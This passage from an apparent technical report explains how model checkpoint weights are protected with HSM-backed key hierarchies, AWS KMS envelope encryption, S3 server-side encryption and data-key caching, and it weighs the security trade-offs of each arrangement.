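# Hardware security modules and key hierarchies for encrypting large model checkpoints

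## Checkpoints, keys and hardware security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them internally without revealing them. Developers of large AI models can use HSMs to protect their models' weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid for the training, so a developer that does not publish them has good reason to encrypt them in storage. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes, but a cloud service built on HSMs may accept only a few kilobytes at a time. Developers therefore usually keep one small key inside the HSM and encrypt the weights elsewhere, with other keys that the small key protects. This arrangement, in which keys protect other keys, is called a key hierarchy.

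### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is the saved state of a model, above all its weights. A checkpoint saved during training also holds the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights after each batch of data, because training cannot properly resume without it. Adam, the optimizer used to train most large language models, keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients (the slopes that determine which way training moves the weight) and another of their squares.

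In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) list the contents of such a checkpoint for a model with 166.7 billion parameters (individual weights). Their software saves each weight and its two averages as 4-byte numbers, so each parameter takes 12 bytes and the files came to 1,863 GiB, or about 2 TB. Everything else needed to resume the run, such as step counters, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator, took up roughly 0.04 GiB.

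A finished model needs only the weights, often in a shorter number format. The cases that follow all use the example of a model with 400 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. Its weights occupy 800 GB, which would fill 160 shards (the files that together make up a checkpoint) of 5 GB each. Some real models are close to this size. SemiAnalysis lists a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, which its developer released in a 2-byte format. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a test case in *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), stores 1.6 trillion parameters in 805 GB, about half a byte for each.

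Optimizer state would make the example several times larger. The standard accounting comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory in training, and gives 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter. Two of those bytes hold gradients, which a checkpoint leaves out. The other 14 look like this for 400 billion parameters:

| Part of the training state | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 2-byte working copy | 2 | 0.8 TB |
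| Weights, 4-byte master copy | 4 | 1.6 TB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 3.2 TB |
| Total | 14 | 5.6 TB |

Software that saves no working copy, as in the Olmo-core case, needs only 4.8 TB. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that agree with this accounting. A model of 13 billion parameters had 25 GB of weights and 148 GB of optimizer files, a ratio of about one to six. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 800 GB.

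### Shards and their readers

Training software splits checkpoints because no single machine holds the whole state. Each GPU holds part of it, and all of them can write their parts at once. The 13-billion-parameter model of Maurya and colleagues produced 204 files this way. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), each GPU typically writes its own shard of the optimizer state, but the weights go into one consolidated file so they are ready to use at any time.

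Published models also come in shards, whose size is chosen mainly for convenience. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library for a time split large checkpoints into shards of at most 5 GB, a figure the *Transformers documentation* attributed to the limits of free-tier GPUs. The current default in Hugging Face's *Loading models* guide is 50 GB, which would give the running example 16 shards instead of 160. If each shard has its own key, the number of keys therefore depends on a setting that nobody chose with keys in mind.

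An index file records which shard holds each parameter. In the popular safetensors format, described in *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), each shard starts with a readable header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of every tensor (an array of weights). The raw numbers follow. A program can read the header and then fetch only the tensors it needs. Encrypting the whole file as one block, including the header, prevents this.

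Three groups of machines read checkpoints. Training jobs read them on restart, which happens often at scale. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 run used about 16,000 GPUs for 54 days and, according to Maurya and colleagues, had a failure every 2.8 hours. Evaluation jobs load intermediate checkpoints to measure the model's progress. Serving machines load the finished weights to answer users.

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports how often jobs on ByteDance's AI platform had to rearrange a checkpoint for a different set of GPUs over six months: 1,870 times to resume pre-training, 13,080 times to move a model to another stage of training, and 19,844 times for evaluation. The count excludes loads that needed no rearranging and includes image and video models as well as text models, so it can't show the overall mix of jobs that read language-model checkpoints. Still, about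 95 percent of the counted loads were for something other than the pre-training run that had written the checkpoint. Each of those jobs needs the weights in readable form, and if the weights are stored encrypted, each needs a way to access the key.

Serving a model also requires loading its checkpoint. *FlashBoot* (Zhu and colleagues) lists four occasions for this: a first deployment, the return of a model that the operator had unloaded to free up GPUs, the addition of copies when demand rises, and recovery from faults. Their system can also copy the weights to new machines directly from GPUs that already hold them, which takes about a third of a second for several copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A machine that gets its weights this way never opens the encrypted file, so it doesn't need a key and no HSM controls the copy.

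### Encryption, nonces and tags

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The standard cipher is AES, used here with 256-bit (32-byte) keys. AES suits large files because it is fast and runs on ordinary processors.

Secrecy is only half of what a checkpoint needs. An attacker who can write to the storage might change the weights without being able to read them, and plain encryption would let the change through. Authenticated encryption (AEAD, for authenticated encryption with associated data) also detects changes. The most common form is AES-GCM, which takes four inputs and gives two outputs:

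(ciphertext, tag) = Encrypt(key, nonce, plaintext, associated data)

The tag is a short checksum that nobody can compute without the key. According to Amazon's AWS cryptography documentation, AES-GCM computes the tag over the ciphertext and the associated data together. The associated data, such as "step 10,000, shard 17 of 160", stay readable. During decryption, the software recomputes the tag and rejects the file if it doesn't match the stored one. So an attacker cannot change a bit in a weight, or substitute shard 17 from an older checkpoint under the new label, without being detected.

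The nonce is a value that must not repeat under the same key. It need not be secret, and software usually stores it with the ciphertext. Its job follows from how AES-GCM works: the cipher turns key and nonce into a long stream of pseudorandom bits and combines them with the plaintext by exclusive-or (⊕), an operation that undoes itself when applied twice. Two files with the same key and nonce get the same stream, which then cancels out:

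ciphertext₁ ⊕ ciphertext₂ = plaintext₁ ⊕ plaintext₂

Reusing a nonce is especially dangerous for model weights because the attacker may already have one of the plaintexts. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model and encrypts both versions with the same key and nonce. An attacker who has both ciphertexts can download the public model and exclusive-or all three to recover the secret version without the key. Repeated nonces also let an attacker forge authentication tags. AES-GCM limits the size of a single message too, as discussed in the case of Google's Tink library.

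### Why the weights stay outside the HSM

Few developers operate HSMs directly. Most cloud customers use a key management service (KMS), a network service that checks permissions and has HSMs carry out key operations on request. The main example below is AWS KMS. AWS calls the customer's top key a KMS key. In the cases here, it is the root key, meaning the top key that the model owner controls and that is usable only inside the HSM. AWS states that these keys never leave its HSMs unencrypted, so the only way to use one is to call the service.

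The simplest plan would be to send the weights to the service and have it encrypt them under the root key. AWS's *encrypt* reference page shows why nobody does. A call to the Encrypt operation with a symmetric key accepts at most 4,096 bytes, and AWS recommends the operation for small items such as a database password. The running example would need

800,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 = 195,312,500 calls.

How long that takes depends on the rate AWS allows. AWS (2024) raised the default quota to 100,000 symmetric operations per second in its Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland regions. At that rate the service can encrypt about 410 MB per second, so the 800 GB take 33 minutes if the customer uses the quota for nothing else. At the lower default of 10,000 per second listed on AWS's *Request quotas* page, they take 5.4 hours. Even at the higher rate, a full training checkpoint of 5.6 TB would take 3.8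 hours, which is longer than the average time between failures in a run like Llama 3's.

These figures make the plan impractical but do not rule it out, since AWS adjusts most quotas on request and the 4,096-byte limit applies to one service. A stronger objection is that an HSM would not protect the weights while they are in use. It protects a key well because every use of the key can take place inside the device. The weights are used on GPUs and must be in plain form there, so an HSM that decrypted all 800 GB would return them to the machine that requested them, leaving them as exposed as before.

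### Envelope encryption

The root key can protect something much smaller than the weights, namely another key. A data key encrypts the weights outside the HSM, and the root key encrypts the data key inside it:

ciphertext = Encrypt(data key, weights)

wrapped key = Encrypt(root key, data key)

Encrypting a key under another key is called wrapping, and decrypting it again is unwrapping. Envelope encryption is the combination of the two formulas, with the wrapped key stored beside the data. (The nonces, tags and associated data are still there; the formulas omit them for brevity.)

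To save the checkpoint in the running example, a machine that holds the weights sends the KMS a GenerateDataKey request naming the root key. The service returns a new data key in two forms, plain and wrapped. The machine encrypts the 160 shards on its own processor with the plain copy, writes the wrapped copy next to them and erases the plain copy from memory. Later, to read the checkpoint, an evaluation job sends the wrapped key to the service. If the job has permission, the HSM unwraps the key, the service returns it, and the job decrypts the shards itself, so one request for a 32-byte key replaces 195 million requests.

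The wrapped key needs no hiding place, since it is useless without the root key. One could wrap the root key under yet another key, and that key under a further one, but as AWS points out, the chain has to end in a key that exists in plain form somewhere. The HSM is there to hold that last key. (AWS KMS has more layers inside the service, which the next case describes.)

Envelope encryption also lets the owner of a checkpoint give another team access without re-encrypting all 800 GB. The owner only has to wrap the 32-byte data key again under a second root key, such as one that belongs to an evaluation team. Revoking access can take more work, because a machine that kept an unencrypted copy of the data key can still decrypt the files, whatever the owner does to the root key. To shut that machine out, the owner would have to create a new data key and re-encrypt all 160 shards.

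This arrangement gives less protection against stolen credentials. Under the impractical plan, a thief would have had to make 195 million calls to read the model, each subject to a permission check and a rate limit. With one data key for the whole checkpoint, a single call is enough, and nothing the thief then does with the weights passes through the KMS. Using a separate data key for each shard raises the number of calls to only 160. The HSM controls only the unwrapping of a data key. Before and after that, the security of the data key and the weights depends on the machines that handle them.

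A key can be stolen, misused or lost. An attacker who steals a copy of a key can decrypt whatever it protects without calling any service. A key is misused when someone whose credentials the KMS accepts has the HSM use it for them, so the weights get out even though the root key stays inside the device. If a key is lost, nobody can use it, including its owner, and every checkpoint that depends on it is unreadable unless another copy of the data key or the weights survives.

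## How AWS KMS protects a checkpoint's data key

AWS KMS creates a checkpoint's data key when a training job saves the checkpoint and unwraps it whenever a job loads the weights. Each time, the data key normally leaves the HSM in plaintext, while the root key stays inside.

AWS describes a tier of web-facing servers, called service hosts, in front of a tier of HSMs. A customer's request travels over TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic, and the connection ends at a service host. The host checks the caller's credentials and permissions, then passes the work that needs a root key to an HSM. AWS (2016) had already described the main parts of this design.

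### The keys above and below the root key

The service encrypts the owner's root key under another key, the domain key, because the HSMs don't store customers' root keys permanently. According to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon Key Management Service*, the service does this when a root key is not in use, and writes the encrypted key to durable storage. AWS's *Domains and domain state* defines a domain as the HSMs, service hosts and human operators that run KMS in one AWS region, together with their rules and secret keys. All the HSMs in a domain share the domain key, so any of them can decrypt a customer's root key and serve a request.

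Another key sits between the root key and the data key. An HSM doesn't wrap data keys with the root key directly. It computes a fresh 256-bit key for each call, here called the call key, with a method that AWS's *Keys* specifies as HMAC-SHA256 in counter mode. HMAC-SHA256 is a keyed hash function: it turns a key and some input into 256 bits that nobody can predict without the key. Counter mode numbers successive blocks of output so that the method can produce keys of any length, but a 256-bit key needs only block 1. Leaving out some fixed fields, the whole chain looks like this, where ‖ joins two values:

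encrypted root key = Encrypt(domain key, root key)

call key = HMAC-SHA256(root key, 1 ‖ N)

wrapped data key = N ‖ Encrypt(call key, data key, labels)

N is a nonce that belongs to the call. The labels are the encryption context, which a later part of this case explains.

Call keys let a root key last much longer. AWS advises encrypting at most 2³² (about 4.3 billion) messages under a single AES-GCM key, because encrypting too much data under one key can leak information. AWS says one root key can safely serve more than 2⁵⁰ encryption requests if each request uses a new call key. At the higher default quota of 100,000 requests per second, a customer would reach 2³² requests in about 12 hours and 2⁵⁰ in about 357 years.

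The chain of encrypted keys ends at the domain key, which the HSMs hold unencrypted. AWS's *Internal communication security* states that an HSM keeps its sensitive keys only in volatile memory and erases them when it shuts down or resets, intentionally or not. Someone who unplugged and stole an HSM would therefore find no domain key in it.

### Saving the checkpoint

The training machine sends a GenerateDataKey request to a service host. The request names the root key and includes labels such as "model = alpha, step = 10000". If the machine has permission, the host forwards the request to an HSM along with the encrypted root key. The HSM decrypts the root key, generates a random data key, derives a call key and wraps the data key with it. An attacker who could predict the random number generator's output could get the data key without breaking any encryption. AWS seeds the generator with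 384 bits of entropy (unpredictable input) and adds more on every call.

The HSM then returns two copies of the data key to the host, one plain and one wrapped, and the host sends both to the training machine. So far, the root key has been in plain form only in the HSM's memory, and only while the HSM handled the request. The data key has been in plain form in the HSM, the service host and the training machine. The training machine needs the plain copy until it has encrypted all 160 shards.

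A scheduler that prepares the job in advance doesn't need the plaintext data key. It can call GenerateDataKeyWithoutPlaintext, which returns only the wrapped key, and the machine that writes the shards can unwrap it later.

The wrapped key is stored beside the shards. It begins with a readable header that, according to AWS's *Customer data operations*, identifies the root key version used to wrap it. The header is part of the associated data, so unwrapping fails if an attacker changes it.

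### Loading it again

To read the checkpoint, an evaluation job sends the wrapped key to KMS in a Decrypt request. AWS lists the steps that happen inside the HSM. The table adds the steps before and after them and shows where each key exists in plaintext, assuming no other request is using the same keys.

| Step | Root key in plain form | Data key in plain form |
|---|---|---|
| The job sends the wrapped key and the labels to a service host | Nowhere | Nowhere |
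| The host checks permissions and sends an HSM the wrapped key, the labels and the encrypted root key | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| The HSM decrypts the root key with the domain key | HSM | Nowhere |
| The HSM reads N from the wrapped key and derives the call key again | HSM | Nowhere |
| The HSM unwraps the data key | HSM | HSM |
| The HSM returns the data key to the host over an encrypted session | Nowhere | HSM, then host |
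| The host returns the data key to the job over TLS | Nowhere | Host, then job |
| The job decrypts the shards | Nowhere | Job |

Both network links are encrypted, but one ends at the service host and the other begins there, so the host briefly holds the data key in plaintext. AWS says that nobody, including its own operators, can access a root key in plaintext. It makes a weaker promise about data keys and other secrets on their way to customers, saying only that it secures them across its infrastructure.

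For most developers, the service host is probably a smaller risk than their own machines, because the evaluation job holds the data key for longer and also holds the decrypted weights. But an attacker who controlled a service host could collect the data keys of every customer whose requests passed through it, and customers cannot inspect the host to rule that out.

AWS offers a variant for machines that can provide attestation, which is signed hardware evidence of the software they are running. According to AWS's *Decrypt*, the caller includes its attestation document in the request, and AWS returns the data key encrypted with a public key from that document. Ordinary software on the caller's side then can't read the response. The case on the Weight Custody Manifest covers such arrangements.

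### The encryption context

The labels in the request form the encryption context. The HSM binds them to the wrapped key as associated data, so a Decrypt request fails unless it includes exactly the same labels. This works only with symmetric root keys, as AWS notes, because the standard asymmetric algorithms in KMS don't support associated data.

Suppose an attacker can write to the storage but has no access to any key. He replaces the checkpoint from step 10,000 with the one from step 9,000, including its shards and wrapped key, because the older model lacks some later safety training. Every file is genuine, and the old data key can decrypt the old shards. But the job requests the data key with the label "step = 10000", and the old key was wrapped with the label "step = 9000", so the HSM does not return it. Labels on the shards would also expose the swap, but only after the job had received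 a data key.

The protection depends on where the job gets its labels. If it reads them from a file next to the shards, the attacker can replace that file too. The job should take them from its own configuration or another source the attacker can't change.

The context's labels are unencrypted and often easy to guess, so they don't stop a caller who already has permission to use the root key. They also protect only the wrapped key, which doesn't change if an attacker swaps shards 17 and 18 of the same checkpoint. Only the shards' associated data will reveal the swap.

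### The session between host and HSM

An HSM sends data keys to a service host in answer to commands from that host. Each side therefore has to verify the other's identity, and the link has to be encrypted. They set up a session with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties compute the same secret after exchanging only public values:

1. The host generates a temporary key pair and signs the public half with its long-term identity key.
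2. The HSM checks the signature against the list of members in the domain, generates its own temporary pair and computes the shared secret. It also creates a random session key, which it encrypts twice: once under the shared secret and once under the domain key.
3. The HSM signs its reply and returns it with both encrypted copies. The host checks the signature and decrypts the first copy to get the session key.

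The host can't decrypt the second copy, but it attaches that copy to every later command. Any HSM in the domain can decrypt it with the domain key and read the command, even if a different HSM took part in the exchange. After a fixed period the copy expires, and the host has to negotiate again.

This is convenient for a large service, but it makes the domain key more valuable to an attacker. Someone who stole the domain key and had recorded the traffic between hosts and HSMs could recover the session keys and read the data keys in that traffic. They could also decrypt any stored root keys they had copied.

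### Operators and quorum-signed commands

The sessions carry commands that use customers' keys. Changes to the domain itself, such as adding an HSM, removing an operator or rotating the domain key, need a command signed by several AWS operators, called a quorum-signed command. The operators sign in turn, each using a private key on their own hardware token. The HSM checks each signature against the public keys in the domain's records and checks that the signers satisfy the rule for that command, for example two people with a certain role.

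Changing the domain takes two commands. The first makes an HSM produce a new domain token, a signed record of the domain's members, operators and rules. The token also contains the domain keys, encrypted separately for each member HSM. No HSM changes its behaviour until the second command, which goes to every HSM on the new list. Each one then verifies and installs the token. The HSMs never communicate directly with each other, so a service host distributes the tokens, which it can do without learning the domain keys.

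Each domain covers a single region, so AWS offers multi-Region keys for developers who want to serve a model from several. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* describes how the service copies the root key to the other regions without exposing it in plain form, after which each copy can unwrap data keys that any other copy wrapped. The checkpoint's owner must then trust the HSMs and operators of every region that has a copy to protect the root key.

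The quorum rules restrict only AWS's staff. A Decrypt request needs no operator's signature, so an intruder with a customer's valid credentials faces no quorum check, as the Capital One case will show.

### The machine-checked proof

Above all, quorum rules have to stop an attacker from adding to the domain a fake HSM whose private keys he holds. If he succeeded, the next domain token would include a copy of the domain keys encrypted for him. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2019) describe this attack in *A Machine-Checked Proof of Security for AWS Key Management Service* and prove that the domain management protocol prevents it under certain assumptions. Three of the ten authors worked at AWS.

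The security model includes HSMs, service hosts and operators. The adversary can insert, delete and alter messages between them, choose when each operation happens, create fake identities and control dishonest operators. The adversary can also obtain individual domain keys, which lets the proof show that the others remain safe. Because the adversary can halt the service, the result covers secrecy and correctness but not availability.

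The definition of security compares two worlds. In the real world, the protocol encrypts messages under domain keys. In the ideal world, an imaginary service encrypts a string of zeros of the same length instead, and answers decryption requests by looking up the original message in a table. Ciphertexts in the ideal world therefore reveal only the length of a message. If no attacker can tell the two worlds apart, the real ciphertexts reveal no more than that either. The theorem states that the probability of breaking the protocol is smaller than

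2 · ((q_ops + q_hsm) · ε_sig + q_dom · ε_aead + ε_hash + ε_pke + ε_coll)

The three q's are upper limits on the number of operators, HSMs and domain keys. The first four ε's are the probabilities of breaking the signatures, the authenticated encryption, the hash function, and the public-key encryption that protects domain keys inside a token. The last ε is the small probability that two signature keys are the same. If there are 1,000 operators and 1,000 HSMs, and the probability of forging a signature is 2⁻¹²⁸, the signature term is about 2⁻¹¹⁷, which is still negligible. The bound grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

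The proof relies mainly on induction. Each version of the domain's records contains a hash of the previous version. An HSM signs a new version only if the HSM belongs to the old one and a quorum of the old operators has vouched for every new member. Suppose the old version contains only genuine members and every quorum includes at least one honest operator. An honest operator never vouches for a fake, so the new version also contains only genuine members. The same reasoning applies to every later change, so if the first version contains only genuine members, all later versions do too.

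A program called EasyCrypt checked the proof, which is about 15,000 lines long. Readers don't have to verify each step, but they do have to trust EasyCrypt and judge whether the definitions, including 500 lines that specify the protocol, describe the system correctly.

The theorem depends most on its assumption about operators. If commands need two signatures, one dishonest employee can't break the protocol, but two who collude can. No mathematical proof can show whether AWS's hiring and supervision make such collusion unlikely. The theorem also assumes that the service hosts are genuine, follow the protocol and begin with an honest domain.

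The proof covers the domain protocol, which encrypts and decrypts customers' root keys. It does not cover how KMS uses those root keys to wrap a checkpoint's data key, or the session that carries the data key to the service host. Almeida and colleagues discuss corrupt hosts in an appendix and expect the proof could accommodate them, but did not formalize this. Even if the domain protects its own keys, a corrupt host would see the data keys that pass through it.

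AWS's code, about 16,500 lines of Java, is also outside the proof. AWS tests it against the protocol and, whenever the code changes, automatically checks that no command can return a domain key unencrypted. All this is strong evidence that the top of the hierarchy is sound, but little evidence that the data key is safe once the HSM has released it.

### Rotation

Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one while the system keeps running. AWS KMS rotates its domain keys every day and re-encrypts the stored root keys under the new domain key, leaving the root keys themselves unchanged. Expired domain keys remain available for decryption for some days and are then deleted.

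Customers can choose whether to rotate the root keys they manage. If they turn on automatic rotation, it happens once a year by default, but they can set any period from 90 to 2,560 days. They can also rotate a key on demand. At each rotation, KMS adds a new version of the root key and keeps all the old ones. If this happens during a training run, KMS wraps the data keys of later checkpoints under the new version, while those of earlier checkpoints stay under the old one. An evaluation job can open both without code changes because the header of each wrapped key identifies the right version.

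AWS sees little security benefit in scheduled rotation. When it announced flexible rotation periods in 2024, it argued that root keys can't leak from the HSMs and that call keys prevent their overuse, so customers need rotation mainly to satisfy auditors and regulations. AWS has an interest in calling its HSMs leakproof, but even if they aren't, a flaw that let an attacker extract one version of a root key would probably expose the next, since the same HSMs protect both. Rotation doesn't prevent misuse either, because a caller with permission to use the root key can unwrap data keys from every version.

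An owner can use ReEncrypt to move old checkpoints to a new root key. The caller sends a wrapped data key and names the new root key. KMS unwraps the data key, wraps it under the new root key and returns only the new wrapped copy, so the caller never sees the unwrapped key. The request can also replace the labels. The old root key has to remain in service until every checkpoint has moved, and AWS's *Rotate keys manually* warns customers to keep it enabled for this reason. Once the owner disables it, KMS can no longer unwrap the old copies.

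None of these measures helps if the data key itself has leaked. Suppose a faulty training script writes the data key for step 10,000 into a log file, and an intruder finds it. Rotating the root key does not change the data key, and AWS says that rotation will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key. ReEncrypt wraps the same data key again. Disabling the root key may even do harm, since it stops legitimate jobs from unwrapping the data key, while the intruder can still decrypt the checkpoint without KMS.

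The owner has to re-encrypt the shards under a new data key, just as when shutting out a machine that kept the old one. The owner then has to delete the old shards everywhere, including backups and earlier versions that the storage service may have kept, because the leaked key still decrypts them. Neither step protects encrypted shards that the intruder has already copied, since the intruder can still decrypt those copies.

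## Amazon S3 and the reuse of data keys across shards

An evaluation job that loads a checkpoint makes one Decrypt request if the shards share a data key, or 160 if each shard has its own. Serving the model from 1,000 servers takes 1,000 times as many requests. Software can reduce the number by reusing a key after it has left the HSM, but then the HSM is not involved in most reads. The risk depends on which machine keeps the key and how many files the key can decrypt. Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, stores each file as an object in a container called a bucket and offers several arrangements for handling data keys.

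### Who unwraps the data key

S3 can encrypt the shards itself through server-side encryption with KMS keys (SSE-KMS). When a training job uploads a shard, S3 requests a data key from KMS, encrypts the shard and stores the wrapped key in the object's metadata. When a server requests the shard, S3 has KMS unwrap the data key, decrypts the shard and sends the plaintext weights over TLS. AWS says that S3 removes the plaintext data key from memory as soon as possible after each use.

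With client-side encryption, the server does this work itself, like the evaluation job in the previous case. S3 never receives the unencrypted weights or the plaintext data key.

Under SSE-KMS, the server never holds a data key, so an intruder on that server can't steal a 32-byte key and decrypt the shards elsewhere. The intruder has to copy the weights or use the server's credentials to download them. But the owner has to trust S3 with both the data keys and the unencrypted weights.

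With SSE-KMS, a reader also needs permission to decrypt with the root key, in addition to permission to fetch the object, and has to sign each request with valid credentials. Anonymous visitors therefore can't read the shards even if someone makes the bucket public by mistake. S3's default encryption, which has covered all new uploads since January 2023, uses keys that S3 manages and requires no separate key permission.

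The key permissions only partly separate writers from readers. A job that uploads a shard in a single request needs permission only for GenerateDataKey. A job that uploads it in several parts, the usual method for large files, also needs permission for Decrypt. Only S3's own permissions can then stop the job from reading back what it wrote.

SSE-KMS does little to prevent tampering by someone with permission to upload. If an attacker replaces shard 17 with altered weights, S3 encrypts the new file and later decrypts it for every reader. With client-side encryption, readers can detect the change as long as the attacker has no access to a suitable key.

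### SageMaker's checkpoint settings

SageMaker AI, AWS's service for training and running models, encrypts checkpoints on the server side. AWS's *Encryption at rest for multi-turn reinforcement learning* describes the settings for one type of fine-tuning job. By default, SageMaker uses a key that AWS owns. Customers can control the root key by naming their own in the KmsKeyArn field of the job's output settings. SageMaker then uses that key for the checkpoints from which a job can resume and for the finished adapter, a small set of extra weights that this kind of fine-tuning produces.

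The job accesses the root key through a role when it saves output in the customer's bucket. A role is a set of permissions that the customer defines and a program can assume. The job uses a grant, a permission on the key that ends with the job, when it stores temporary checkpoints on SageMaker's platform. A job that continues from an earlier job's checkpoint gets a second grant, which allows it only to decrypt that checkpoint. The encryption context contains the name of the job that wrote the data, so a grant for one job's checkpoint can't be used to decrypt another's.

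Under AWS's sample policy, the role can use the root key only through S3. An intruder with the role's credentials therefore can't call KMS directly to collect data keys, but S3 will still decrypt any file the role is allowed to read.

AWS states that SageMaker does not cache data keys and that each S3 read or write triggers its own KMS call. If the owner revokes the role's permission during a load, the next read fails. Files that the job has already copied to a local disk are encrypted separately. AWS's *Key Management* explains that customers can choose a KMS key for the network disks attached to SageMaker machines, but not on machine types with built-in disks, where a hardware module on the machine encrypts the local storage. A checkpoint copied to a built-in disk is no longer under the owner's root key.

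### Request quotas and prices

If 1,000 servers each read 160 separately keyed shards, KMS has to unwrap 160,000 keys. Besides the default quotas of 100,000 and 10,000 requests per second mentioned earlier, AWS sets a quota of 20,000 for six regions, including Frankfurt and Tokyo. Requests that S3 makes on a customer's behalf count toward the quota. A root key in a custom key store (the customer's own HSM cluster or an external key manager) has a further limit of 1,800 requests per second. AWS charges $1 a month for the root key and $0.03 per 10,000 requests, after 20,000 free requests a month.

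The table ignores the free requests and assumes that nothing else uses the quota. Each time is the minimum KMS would need to answer all the requests.

| How 1,000 servers read the checkpoint | Requests | At 100,000 per second | At 10,000 per second | At 1,800 per second | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSE-KMS, shards fetched in 100 MB parts | 8,000,000 | 80 s | 13 min | 74 min | $24 |
| One data key per shard, unwrapped once per server | 160,000 | 1.6 s | 16 s | 89 s | $0.48 |
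| One key for the checkpoint, cached on each server | 1,000 | 0.01 s | 0.1 s | 0.6 s | $0.003 |

Price is hardly a reason to avoid 160,000 requests, and the quota usually isn't either. A server with a 100-gigabit network connection needs at least 64 seconds to download 800 GB, so the requests average at most 2,500 per second, which exceeds only the limit for custom key stores. AWS's advice to cache keys when an application reaches its quota dates from when quotas were lower. Until July 2024, AWS allowed 50,000 requests per second in the three regions that now have 100,000. When AWS introduced caching, it told customers that they didn't need it if a higher quota would solve the problem.

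The quota becomes a serious obstacle in the first row. Programs often fetch a large file in parallel parts, or fetch only the tensors they need. Under plain SSE-KMS, S3 calls KMS for every request, even if the last one was for the same shard. With parts of 100 MB, each server makes 8,000 requests, and the whole fleet would make 125,000 per second during a 64-second load. KMS would throttle them even in the regions with the highest default quota. Client-side encryption avoids this because a server can download the ciphertext in any number of parts and still unwrap the shard's data key only once.

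### S3 Bucket Keys

AWS's remedy for server-side encryption is a bucket-level key that S3 keeps for a while and reuses. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* describes the arrangement, which for a checkpoint works like this:

1. When the training job uploads the first shard, S3 obtains a bucket-level key from KMS and keeps it temporarily.
2. S3 uses that key to create a separate data key for each shard, without calling KMS again.
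3. When a server reads a shard, S3 needs KMS only if it doesn't already hold the right bucket-level key for that requester.

AWS says bucket-level keys can reduce the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 percent. S3 fetches a bucket-level key at least once per requester, so the saving depends on who counts as a requester. At first, every temporary login session counted separately, which reduced the saving for customers with large clusters. According to AWS's *Enhance savings for read-heavy workloads with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, sessions of the same role with identical restrictions now share a key. If the 1,000 servers all use one role, the 8 million requests in the table could fall to a few.

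The later reads skip the KMS key policy, the owner's list of who may use the root key, as well as the HSM. S3 still checks its own permissions. Suppose the owner removes the servers' permission to use the root key but leaves their S3 permissions in place. They can continue to read shards until the bucket-level key expires, and AWS describes its lifetime only as limited, without giving a figure. (Fewer KMS calls also mean fewer log entries, which matters in the Capital One case.)

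Bucket Keys also make the encryption context less specific. S3 normally uses the object's name as the context, so an owner can write a key policy that lets the evaluation team decrypt only the files from step 10,000. With a Bucket Key, the context contains the bucket's name instead, so that policy stops working. The owner then has to enforce the restriction through S3's permissions or put the checkpoints in separate buckets.

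Turning on a Bucket Key affects only new objects, so the owner has to copy existing checkpoints for them to use it. In directory buckets, which S3 offers for fast access, AWS keeps Bucket Keys on for all reads and writes, and customers can't disable them. SageMaker's guarantee of a KMS call for every read presumably holds only for buckets without a Bucket Key.

### The data-key cache of the AWS Encryption SDK

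For client-side encryption, AWS provides a programming library called the AWS Encryption SDK. By default, it uses a new data key for every file it encrypts. It also offers data-key caching, which keeps an unwrapped data key in memory so that the program can use it again. AWS's *Data key caching details* sets out the procedure. Applied to the example, it has three steps:

1. The training job encrypts shard 1 with the labels "model = alpha, step = 10000". The cache is empty, so the library gets a data key from KMS and saves the plain and wrapped copies in memory.
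2. The job encrypts shard 2 with the same labels. The library finds the saved key, uses it again and writes the same wrapped key into the file. It does the same for the other 158 shards.
3. A server reads shard 1, has KMS unwrap the data key and caches the plain copy. The other shards contain the same wrapped key, so the server can decrypt them without another call.

A read-side cache therefore helps only if the writer reused the data key. If each shard contains a different wrapped key, the server needs 160 calls whatever its cache size. The same problem arises when many machines write a training checkpoint together. Each machine has its own cache and gets its own data key, so a checkpoint written by 20 machines would require 20,000 unwraps across the fleet.

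The 160 shards can share a data key without all being encrypted with the same AES-GCM key, because the library caches a data key only if it derives the encryption keys from it. AWS says this avoids the cryptographic limit on how much data one key may encrypt.

The labels are a bigger difficulty because the library reuses a cached key for encryption only if they match exactly. Adding a label such as "shard = 17" would therefore require a new data key for every shard. Without shard numbers in the labels, an attacker could swap two shards from the same checkpoint and both would decrypt correctly. The loading program has to detect the swap another way, for instance by comparing the tensor names in each decrypted header with the checkpoint's index.

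A job can also fail to use the cache without anyone noticing. The library doesn't cache keys for data of unknown size, such as a shard that the job encrypts while producing it, unless the job states the size in advance. To check that a job used the cache, the owner can compare the wrapped keys in two shards, which should be identical.

AWS's *Data key caching* (2026) advises customers to use caching cautiously and only when they need it to meet performance goals. The example, at 48 cents per load, barely meets that condition unless it uses a custom key store.

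### The hierarchical keyring

Newer versions of the library offer an alternative, the hierarchical keyring, which caches a branch key one level above the data keys. KMS wraps the branch key under the root key, and a table in DynamoDB, an AWS database, stores the wrapped key. Each shard still has its own data key, which the library wraps under a key derived from the branch key.

To encrypt a shard, the library takes these steps, as AWS describes them:

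1. It generates a data key on the local machine.
2. It looks for the branch key in its cache. If the branch key isn't there, the library fetches the wrapped copy from the table, has KMS unwrap it and caches the result.
3. It picks a random 16-byte value, called a salt, and uses it with the branch key to compute a 32-byte wrapping key.
4. It wraps the data key with the wrapping key and stores the result in the encrypted file, together with the salt and the version of the branch key.

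AWS specifies the same method that KMS uses for its call keys. In the notation of the previous case, again without some fixed fields:

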